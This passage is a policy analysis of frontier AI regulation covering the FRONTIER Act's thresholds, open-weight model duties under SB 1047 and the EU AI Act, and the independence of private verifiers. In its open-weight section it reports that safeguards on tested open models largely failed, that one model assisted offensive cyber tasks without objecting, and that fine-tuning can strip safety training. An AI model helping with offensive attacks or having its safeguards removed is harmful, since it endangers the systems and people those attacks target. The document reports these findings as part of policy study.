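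The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department correct only one of these errors. The department could use regulations to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years, but it could not lower them. The bill requires the department to choose levels that cover developers who pose catastrophic risk and exclude those who do not, taking account of improvements in efficiency. But if more efficient training made models below 10²⁶ operations dangerous, the department could not lower the threshold to cover them.

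The restriction is defensible because an agency that can lower a threshold can extend the law to thousands of companies that had no say when Congress passed it, and investors in small firms would have to allow for that possibility. Letting the agency only raise the threshold guarantees that it will not widen the law, and Congress could still do so itself.

But Congress acts slowly, and companies could lobby the department to raise the threshold, knowing that it could not later reverse the increase. A higher threshold for the top tier might exempt the fourth- or fifth-largest lab from outside assessment. The restriction is also more serious because the bill would displace state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. If the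 federal threshold missed a dangerous model, a state could not cover it with such a rule.

Other laws are more flexible. The European Commission can amend its thresholds to reflect progress in algorithms and hardware. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a review that considers international standards and federal law, though the state legislature would have to adopt any change. Parshall has asked Congress to let the department lower the computing threshold. A compromise would let it do so only after publishing evidence of a specific danger and giving small developers a year's notice.

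### Risks that the exemptions leave uncovered

Some critics think the laws already exempt too much. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argued that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large general-purpose ones, or more. It proposed using a system's intended use and training data to decide whether it needs safeguards. For example, a model that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first can hurt patients even if it was trained with little compute.

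That is a good argument for hospital rules, but a weaker one for requiring a frontier audit of the hospital's supplier. Maldonado recommended keeping the two kinds of law separate, with frontier laws for catastrophic risk and others for discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Extending frontier duties to every sensitive use would cover the small custom models that Sacks worries about, and the audits would mostly test for dangers those models do not pose.

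The complaint is much stronger for small models that could contribute to a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act covers only models that learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, so a specialised model for designing viruses would fall outside it at any size. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A similar rule would cover some small firms and university laboratories, but it would do so because of a particular danger.

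The bill also leaves gaps among the developers it covers. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but only companies in the top tier have to retain an IVO. Parshall noted that the department's emergency power to stop a model would extend to every frontier developer, while this early warning would cover about five. The fifteenth-largest developer might have a model as dangerous as the fifth-largest's, but nobody outside the company would be required to look for the danger.

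Legislators could narrow these gaps without requiring every developer to undergo an expensive audit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended computing power as a first filter because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, but warned against using it alone to decide which precautions a model needs. A law could require a short set of tests for dangerous abilities in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and reserve full audits for models that show those abilities. If the tests cost $200,000, they would add about 1.4% to the cost of a $14 million training run. The government could pay for a small developer's first round of tests.

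Requiring a full audit only when tests reveal a dangerous ability would be fairer than a single fixed threshold, but less predictable. A startup can estimate how many computing operations training will take before it raises any money, but it may not learn what its model can do until it has paid for the training. Investors would have to accept some risk of a much larger bill after testing. That bill would fall mainly on companies whose models turned out to need the scrutiny, which is easier to justify than charging every small developer for a full audit.

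## What do safety mandates do to open-weight models?

An exemption for small developers does not protect a startup from losing the model it builds on. Many small firms adapt an open-weight model published by a larger company instead of training their own from scratch, which could cost more than $100 million. If a safety mandate persuades the larger company to stop publishing its models, those firms lose their means of entering the market.

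Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta train large models and release the weights. Small teams fine-tune these models on their own data and often publish the result. Ordinary businesses run customised models for their staff or customers. Sacks had these businesses in mind when he attacked Amodei's plan. A mandate's effect on each group depends on drafting details that rarely come up in public debate.

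### Why the same duty weighs more on an open developer

A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it where the developer can't monitor its use. The same rule can therefore require different things of open and closed developers.

| Duty | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Tests the model with its safeguards in place | Must also find out what the model can do without them |
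| Report misuse | Can look for it in its own records | Depends on outsiders to report it |
| Correct a fault | Updates the copy that customers use | Can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Switches it off | Can stop distributing it, but cannot recall copies |

Open developers may also have less income to pay for compliance. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, and that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Suppose customers spend $300 million a year on a model. A closed developer collects all of it, while an open developer whose own hosting service wins a tenth of the business collects $30 million. A $3 million testing bill is 1% of the closed developer's revenue and 10% of the open developer's.

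Meta can cover these costs with advertising revenue and Alibaba with cloud revenue, so the burden is heaviest for a lab with no other source of income. However, such a lab's low revenue may help it by keeping it below the revenue thresholds in American laws.

### Who would owe what under three laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, the EU AI Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act treat the three groups differently.

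| Law or bill | Company that releases weights | Team that adapts them | Business that runs a customised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Testing, audits and reasonable care above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Nothing if fine-tuning costs under $10 million | Nothing for running the model |
| EU AI Act | Light duties, or full systemic-risk duties, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Duties for its own changes if they are large | No duties as a model developer, though rules on particular uses may apply |
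| FRONTIER Act | A public report and incident reports above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Unclear | Nothing for running a model, but unclear if it does its own fine-tuning |

### SB 1047 and other people's changes

Early versions of SB 1047 alarmed open-weight developers. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a model's dangerous abilities counted even if they appeared only after fine-tuning. The bill also set no point at which someone who changed a model took over responsibility for it. Mowshowitz, who wanted a strong bill, argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a company releasing weights might have been liable for an unrelated model that someone later trained on top of its own.

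The other worry was the duty to be able to shut a model down, which no developer can do to a copy on a stranger's computer. In June 2024, amendments limited this duty to copies the developer controls. The duty to report safety incidents also covered only those copies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its bill analysis *SB 1047* (2024), assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch. Mowshowitz wrote that open developers no longer had grounds to complain about these duties. He also objected that the exception undermined the bill's safety purpose, because nobody can shut down an open model once other people have copied it.

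Legislators first amended SB 1047 to shift responsibility for a modified model to anyone who fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used in its original training. They then replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and in August they added a minimum cost of $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote while working for one of the bill's sponsors, stresses that no agency could change the dollar figure. A developer also had to spend that amount itself, so it could not inherit duties from someone else's fine-tuning.

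These changes protected people who adapt a model by leaving its original developer responsible for more. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could meet that responsibility. The original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety against changes using up to nearly a third of the original computing power, even though a tiny fraction of that can alter how a model behaves. A model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion.

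The August amendments eased this problem by requiring reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance. They also made clear that a developer was responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The California Chamber of Commerce had wanted the law to hold the malicious user liable instead of the developer. That is fair for most crimes, but a user who causes mass casualties cannot compensate the victims, and punishment comes too late to help them.

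The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed probably contained a drafting error. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which include most copies without safeguards. The developer's tests still had to cover the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards. The bill would also have given small adapters some protection by voiding contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

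The provision that most affected open release banned developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer of a closed model could reduce that risk by monitoring users and blocking dangerous requests, but the developer of an open model had to show that the model would be safe enough without those controls.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Protecting open weights was not his reason for the veto, and a law written to meet his objection could easily have reached more developers who adapt open-weight models than SB 1047 did.

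### The European exemption

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses a systemic risk, according to guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

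LexBlog explains that the exemption requires a licence that lets people obtain the model without payment, use it for any purpose, change it and redistribute it, although the developer may take reasonable security measures such as verifying users. A licence that makes large competitors ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done, would be hard to fit within these terms. This makes the exemption less useful to companies that want credit for openness while keeping rivals away from their models.

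The exemption does little for developers at the frontier, because an open developer whose model poses a systemic risk has the same heavier duties as a closed one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. A small laboratory with one very capable open model could therefore face the full set of duties while earning almost nothing from it.

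People who adapt existing models have more protection. According to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2025), the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its developer if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, that person's duties cover only the modification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold.

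The rule works less well when nobody knows how much computing power the original model took. The adapter must then use a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. At the H100 prices used earlier, the lower amount costs about $47,000. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations but its developer never published the number, an adapter could exceed the threshold with $47,000 of fine-tuning, although a third of the true figure would cost about $2.3 million. Requiring open developers to publish their training computing power would cost them almost nothing and prevent this problem.

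The one-third threshold is also only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, which may leave a startup's investors with less certainty than they want.

### The FRONTIER Act and an unclear count

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has no exemption for open weights and no minimum size for modifications. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording can be read two ways for a team that fine-tunes someone else's model.

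Suppose a three-person team spends $5,000 fine-tuning an open model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the threshold counts all the computing that went into the model, including the original developer's, the team becomes a frontier developer by producing a frontier model. It would have to publish the basic tier's report and file incident reports, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. If each developer counts only its own computing, the team is far below the threshold.

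The narrower reading fits the sponsors' promise to spare small innovators, and a court might well prefer it. But California's SB 53, which is already in force, uses almost the same words, and a cautious lawyer could not tell someone adapting a model to ignore the broader reading. Under that reading, Sacks's complaint about small custom models would be largely correct. A business that fine-tuned a large open model only for its own staff would not have to publish a report, because it would not be supplying the model to others, but it would have to report incidents. A one-sentence exemption for small modifications would remove the problem.

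The bill's treatment of release is easier to defend. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model for six months might therefore have to publish a new report before publishing the weights. A new report makes sense because the safeguards that protected the public during those six months may no longer work after the release. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for which changes count.

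However, the report might contain very little. It must describe the risk assessments a developer carried out under its safety framework, but the bill does not require developers in the lowest tier to have one. Such a developer could apparently publish a frontier model's weights with a report that listed no tests for catastrophic risk. The bill therefore requires little of a laboratory that spends $400 million, even though it creates uncertainty for a team that spends $5,000.

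The bill sensibly requires large developers to protect only weights that are not public. Its definition of a critical incident is less careful, because it includes "loss of control" of a model without explaining the term. A developer that publishes weights gives up control on purpose, so the definition could be read to cover every open release. Congress presumably does not want that, and it could clarify the definition to exclude them.

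An emergency order under the bill would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order said otherwise. It would bind the original developer, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A hospital that had downloaded a copy months earlier and had no dealings with the developer would probably not be bound. The order could stop the developer from distributing the model further, but many existing copies would remain in use, including those of anyone who wanted the model for an attack.

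### What the public gains from open weights

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed several advantages of open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Users can adapt them to particular tasks and run them without sending data to the developer. The developer cannot change or discontinue a copy that a customer already has. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require.

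Open-weight models can be much cheaper than closed ones. On cybersecurity tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude and 28 cents for DeepSeek, using the developers' advertised prices. A closed developer whose model costs about 45 times as much per task has good reason to fear this competition, and its customers have good reason to fear a law that removes the cheaper model.

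In the earlier example with two incumbents and one entrant, a compliance cost of 100 kept out a company that had to spend 450 to enter. An open model could reduce that 450 to almost nothing for many entrants at once, so a rule that ended open release would protect the incumbents much more than a rule that added paperwork for each entrant. This is a stronger version of a16z's claim that large companies use safety rules against open models, because it holds even if the rules place no duties on those who adapt the models.

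The largest companies do not all want that outcome. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, while Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open weights, since people who run their own models need chips.

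### How far behind are open models?

Open models follow closed ones too closely for regulators to leave them alone and watch only the frontier. Based on cybersecurity tests, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February on 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice exercises to work that needs expert knowledge. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

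The estimate covers only cybersecurity and rests on two open models, and the simulated networks had no defenders. It is also weak evidence of whether open developers will quickly match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in later British and American government tests, a newer Chinese model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.

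AISI reported that safeguards on the open models it tested largely failed to impede its evaluation, and Kimi K3 helped with offensive tasks without objecting. Better training could make future open models more resistant to misuse, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

The gap of several months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find a dangerous class of software flaw today, hospitals and power companies may have about half a year to fix those flaws before a model with similar ability circulates without effective safeguards. Requiring excellent safeguards on closed models gives defenders this time but does not stop the ability from spreading. The case for controlling release is much stronger where half a year is not enough, as might be true for defences against a new pathogen.

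A national law can control only some open-weight releases. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observed that most of the capable open models are Chinese. If an American rule deterred American releases while Chinese ones continued, developers who adapt open models would build on Chinese ones, and the rule would reduce competition in the United States without improving safety much. Congress could forbid American companies to use unapproved foreign models, but that would not stop a criminal from downloading one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

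Federal policy has so far favoured American open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that these models were exempt from the government's voluntary review of frontier models. In September, a bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese alternatives advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The exemption spares open developers a burden, but the government might not examine a model until it is too late to prevent its release.

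### Ways to lighten the burden

The cheapest arrangement is usually to test the original model thoroughly and exempt most of the teams that adapt it. If 10,000 teams adapt one model and each pays $200,000 for tests, the total is $2 billion. Testing the original for $5 million, including what it can do after a skilled person has tried to remove its safeguards, would cost 1/400 as much. This also puts the duty on the general developer, where Laufer and colleagues' model suggests a rule is less likely to backfire.

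Testing the original model cannot reveal every risk, because someone who modifies it may add an ability it did not have, for instance by training it on specialised biological data. The law could exempt small modifications from reports and audits, except for anyone who knowingly adds a catastrophic ability, or who removes safeguards against one and distributes the result. A limit based only on spending, like the one in SB 1047, would be simpler for startups but would also exempt people who spend little to make a model dangerous. The limits of the narrower exemption would still be hard to enforce against someone who publishes anonymously.

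Public money could pay for tests when an open developer cannot. AISI already evaluates open models at government expense. Once the tests exist, the computing for a full run of GLM-5.2 on the simulated network costs only about $46. Staff and test design cost much more, but a public institute can spread those costs over many models. Testing would have to happen earlier, however. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis after Moonshot had published the weights, when a bad result could warn defenders but not prevent the release. A law could offer free testing to developers who provide access a month or two before release.

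The Manhattan Institute has proposed giving leading labs antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Companies that adapt these models could plan around a dependable American supply. But the labs would choose what to release and would want to keep their best models closed, so the plan might help companies that build on the leaders' models more than companies that hope to replace them. A long delay before each release would give defenders more time, but if it exceeded the gap of four to seven months, customers might already have moved to a newer Chinese model.

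Requiring approval before release would also raise a First Amendment question in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considered it unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech, but recommended that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. Those protections would probably be clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a court, which small developers would also want for commercial reasons.

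### Where equal duties and open release conflict

These measures can settle most of the dispute over open models, because most models are not dangerous enough for it to matter whether they are open or closed. In either form, a model can pass the same test if it could not contribute to a catastrophe even without safeguards, and should fail if it remains too dangerous with the best safeguards.

Safety mandates conflict with competition when a model is safe enough only while its developer controls access. Suppose a law allows a release if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in 100,000. A closed model whose developer monitors use and blocks accounts has a chance of one in 200,000 and passes. The same model with open weights has a chance of one in 10,000 and fails. Both developers face the same limit, but only the closed one may release its model. A looser limit for open models would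 preserve competition by accepting ten times the risk that the law otherwise permits. Public funding and exemptions for adapters do not remove this choice between competition and safety, although better safeguards might one day make it less common.

Legislators also have to decide whether a developer may defend a release by pointing to dangerous models that are already available. If a Chinese model with the same abilities is already on thousands of computers, a new American one may add little danger. The FRONTIER Act mostly rules out this defence for dangerous information, because it excuses a model for repeating public information only if that information is also available from a source other than a foundation model. This rule stops developers from using one careless release to justify another. It could also keep an American company out of a market while its foreign competitor's model remained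 available to everyone, including the people the law was meant to stop.

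## Who sets the standards and checks compliance, and how can they be kept independent?

If a law permits a release only when the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in 100,000, someone has to estimate that chance, and legislators seldom do such work themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a private assessor to judge whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Officials and the assessors would decide which precautions meet that standard in practice. A company that lost an argument in Congress could raise it again with them, in technical meetings that few outsiders attend.

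### How capture can enter after a law passes

Industry practice can become the legal standard without any legislator voting on the details. California, for example, requires garages that repair car air conditioning to own equipment that meets a standard set by the Society of Automotive Engineers, a private body. Clark and Hadfield (2020) gave this example in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* and noted that companies usually let employees sit on standards committees as part of their jobs. This gives the committees expertise, but a startup or a charity can rarely spare an engineer for years of meetings. In *Regulatory Markets*, a later version of the paper, Hadfield and Clark called heavy reliance on industry standards a "democratic deficit" because such standards contain value judgements that the public should make.

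The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to draw on "widely-accepted" practices, including the industry's. Only a few companies have run safety programmes for frontier models, so the accepted practices would largely be theirs, and newcomers would have to catch up. The bill limits this danger by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year.

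Companies also help governments design tests. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that firms such as Scale AI set, or helped to set, many of the validation standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. An evaluator may also lose its independence after officials choose it. Scale, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, announced in February 2025 that it would be the American institute's first independent evaluator. Four months later, Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company.

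Officials depend on companies for information as well. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Outsiders can't independently test an unreleased AI model unless its developer cooperates. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and IVOs access to a developer's staff, records and systems, but developers could impose security restrictions. In the annual audits of large developers, these could include limits on taking notes.

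Staff move between the labs and government because few other people understand the technology. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI before becoming head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of capture. Research on finance suggests that the prospect of such a move can make people either more lenient or tougher. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies that were about to hire them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning cases advertised their skill.

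It is hard to tell how often industry influence changes a rule. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, and found 249 cases that fitted its patterns of corporate capture. Reports of industry influence are therefore common, but the count does not establish that the influence led to worse policy, which Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires.

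### When the company under review pays the reviewer

The best-documented failure of this kind involves credit-rating agencies, private firms that grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909. Investors paid for the grades, so an agency that graded borrowers too generously risked losing its customers.

Clark and Hadfield describe two changes that reversed this incentive. In the 1930s American regulators began forbidding banks from buying low-rated bonds, and in 1973 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of a few approved agencies. The second change came in the 1970s, when the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer now needed a good rating to sell to banks and pension funds, and it could go to another agency if it did not get one. The law professor Frank Partnoy called what the agencies sold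 a "regulatory license", because a rating had value to an issuer even if no investor believed it.

Charging bond issuers for ratings had a measurable effect on the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that S&P's were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared once S&P charged them too.

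The worst results came with mortgage securities. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year. Wrong forecasts about house prices explain part of the failure, but the agencies also had little reason to question forecasts that brought in fees.

Congress had already tried to reform the credit rating agencies in 2006. It gave the SEC more power over them but forbade it to regulate "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. Anthropic's leaked draft similarly barred the Commerce Department from setting standards for AI evaluators. After the crash, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office within the SEC to examine each agency at least once a year. The office publishes its findings without naming the agencies that broke the rules, and it cannot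 bring a case itself.

Dodd-Frank also removed a protection that rating agencies had against lawsuits over faulty ratings. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings in offering documents. Some issuers could not legally sell bonds without printing them, so sales stalled, and the SEC waived the requirement within days. Regulators had made the ratings so necessary that they could not risk a dispute with the firms that supplied them.

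The Dodd-Frank reforms seem to have made credit rating agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the reforms, but also issued more false warnings of default, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their conduct before the crisis. But issuers still choose and pay the agencies, and Clark and Hadfield noted in 2020 that S&P and Moody's dominated the market even though the SEC had approved ten firms.

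Competition among rating agencies did not solve the problem either. Clark and Hadfield cite a study in which S&P, after errors had damaged its reputation, won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. An AI verifier could likewise win business with lenient assessments if the law required developers to get a verifier's approval but let them choose the verifier.

### Three ways to organise the checking

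A government regulator writes the rules, inspects companies and punishes breaches. It doesn't compete for the companies' business, but it may still depend on them when it is short of staff. The FAA let aircraft manufacturers choose some of their own employees to certify parts of their aircraft. Before a reform in 2004, the manufacturer paid these engineers but they reported directly to the agency. Afterwards they worked under the manufacturer's managers. Federal investigators found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 such employees and had reviewed nine of them in a year. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Keeping safety regulation separate from decisions about the number of airlines had worked well for competition, but it did not protect the FAA from depending on Boeing.

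Clark and Hadfield proposed a market of licensed private regulators instead. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, so he has helped to lead two of the companies such a market would regulate. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators whose methods can achieve it.
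2. Every company must hire one of these regulators, and it may switch to another.
3. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
4. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on leniency, since all of them would have to achieve the same result. Investors would have a reason to fund better testing tools, and engineers could leave the labs to start testing companies. The government would also have fewer firms to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies in Clark and Hadfield's illustration.

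The proposal works only if the government can measure the result. It can count car crashes every month, but there may be no AI catastrophe to count until it is too late. A regulator with poor methods could therefore look as good as one with excellent methods for years. Clark and Hadfield conceded that such a market might fail if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI, and frontier AI is closer to that case than to a market with 1,000 companies.

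Medical device auditing is a more hopeful precedent. Manufacturers hire private auditors, and officials from several countries sometimes watch the auditors at work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 approved or provisionally approved auditing firms. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge whether the scheme made devices safer. But with thousands of manufacturers to audit, an auditor can lose one client without serious harm to its business. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield still recommends regulatory markets, along with registration of frontier models and autonomous AI agents.

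Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit the developers that join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private body withdrew the certificate. The commission would periodically audit and re-license each private body and could close one that ignored breaches.

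Ball's plan is less likely than a compulsory licence to keep competitors out, because a newcomer could enter the market without a certificate. Open-weight developers could also have their own private body, with standards that suit them. Ball argued that competition between bodies would stop rules from becoming ever more complex and expensive. But protection from lawsuits could be worth billions of dollars to a leading lab, giving it a strong reason to look for the least demanding body. Victims would bear some of the losses from a bad certificate, because they could no longer sue the developer for ordinary negligence.

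The simplest arrangement is to let evaluators certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft. New evaluators can start work at once, and there is no licensing office to capture. But nobody has the power to remove an evaluator that sells lenient evaluations. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to the annual audits of large developers. Auditors would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. The developer could not make payment depend on the results, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

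| | Government regulator | Licensed private verifiers | Self-certified evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed tests | The agency | Each verifier, to achieve a result the government sets | Each evaluator |
| Who picks the checker | The agency | The company, from a licensed list | The company |
| Who can remove a bad checker | The agency's leaders | The licensing office | Nobody directly |
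| Easiest route for capture | Staff and information | The verifier's fees or the licensing office | The evaluator's fees |

A licence does not guarantee a verifier's independence. Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argued that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and criticised several proposals for preventing it. In a licensed market, a company can reward a lenient verifier with its business, or it can persuade the licensing office to accept weak methods, in which case even an honest verifier will apply a weak test. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that private regulators might help companies cheat, and relied on a government willing to revoke licences to prevent this, but that safeguard fails if the government is already under the industry's influence.

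### Should verifiers earn a bounty for what they catch?

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a regulatory market and found that paying verifiers for each violation they catch would make them less alert.

In the model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which costs it 1 for each company it oversees. A regulator that invests (a good regulator) catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one that doesn't (a poor regulator) never does. AI companies see the regulator's decision and then choose whether to develop safely, which is slower. Many learn to develop safely only when they face a good regulator. The government pays regulators up to 1.2 per company under one of two schemes. The table shows what a regulator earns when companies develop safely only under good regulators.

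| Payment scheme | Regulator invests | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty: the government pays only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive: the government pays unless it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator that buys good tools deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies go back to cutting corners. The vigilant incentive pays a good regulator for deterring unsafe behavior, which leaves it with 0.2. A poor regulator has to return the money when the government discovers what it missed.

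The payment must be large enough to make the investment worthwhile. If the extra cost of good tools is c and a poor regulator catches an unsafe company with probability p, the payment must exceed

c ÷ (1 − p²)

The probability of catching an unsafe company is squared because a regulator that oversees two unsafe rivals keeps its payment only if it catches both. If good regulation costs the regulator 1 and a poor regulator catches nothing, any payment above 1 makes good regulation more profitable. If the poor regulator catches half of the unsafe companies, the payment must exceed 1.33. With a payment of 1.2, the poor regulator would then earn 0.3 on average and the good one only 0.2.

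Bova and colleagues found that very generous payments keep regulators vigilant even where the risk is low, so they slow down harmless work. They still concluded that, when the risks are uncertain, a regulatory market would balance safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation would.

That conclusion may not hold for frontier AI. The simulations have 50 regulators and 50 companies, whereas the FRONTIER Act's top tier might contain five companies. The model also matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the main fault in credit ratings, where companies could leave a strict agency for a lenient one. The vigilant incentive works only if the government can discover what the private regulator missed. Unless officials repeat some of the tests themselves, they may learn of a missed danger only when it does harm.

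### The FRONTIER Act's safeguards

The FRONTIER Act combines a licensed market with a government power to stop models. A new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs that assess the largest developers. Each applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Regulations would also require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and audit their own leaders and staff for ties to the industry.

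The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, praised the bill for using private expertise while leaving the licensing criteria to the government. Fathom, an organisation that has promoted independent verification for two years, liked that the bill sets one public standard without writing a single testing method into law. Flexible methods are an advantage in a field that changes this fast, but they also mean that much of the law's strictness would depend on which plans the under secretary accepted.

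The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if an IVO:

- submitted a materially misleading plan or seriously failed to follow it
- lost its independence from the industry
- used methods that new technology had made obsolete
- broke its other duties under the law
- verified models that turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make

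The last ground resembles the vigilant incentive, but it uses the licence instead of the payment. It gives an IVO a strong reason to report a problem early, even if that might annoy its client. The IVO would also send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep a bad report from the government. The under secretary could order a further assessment to check the findings.

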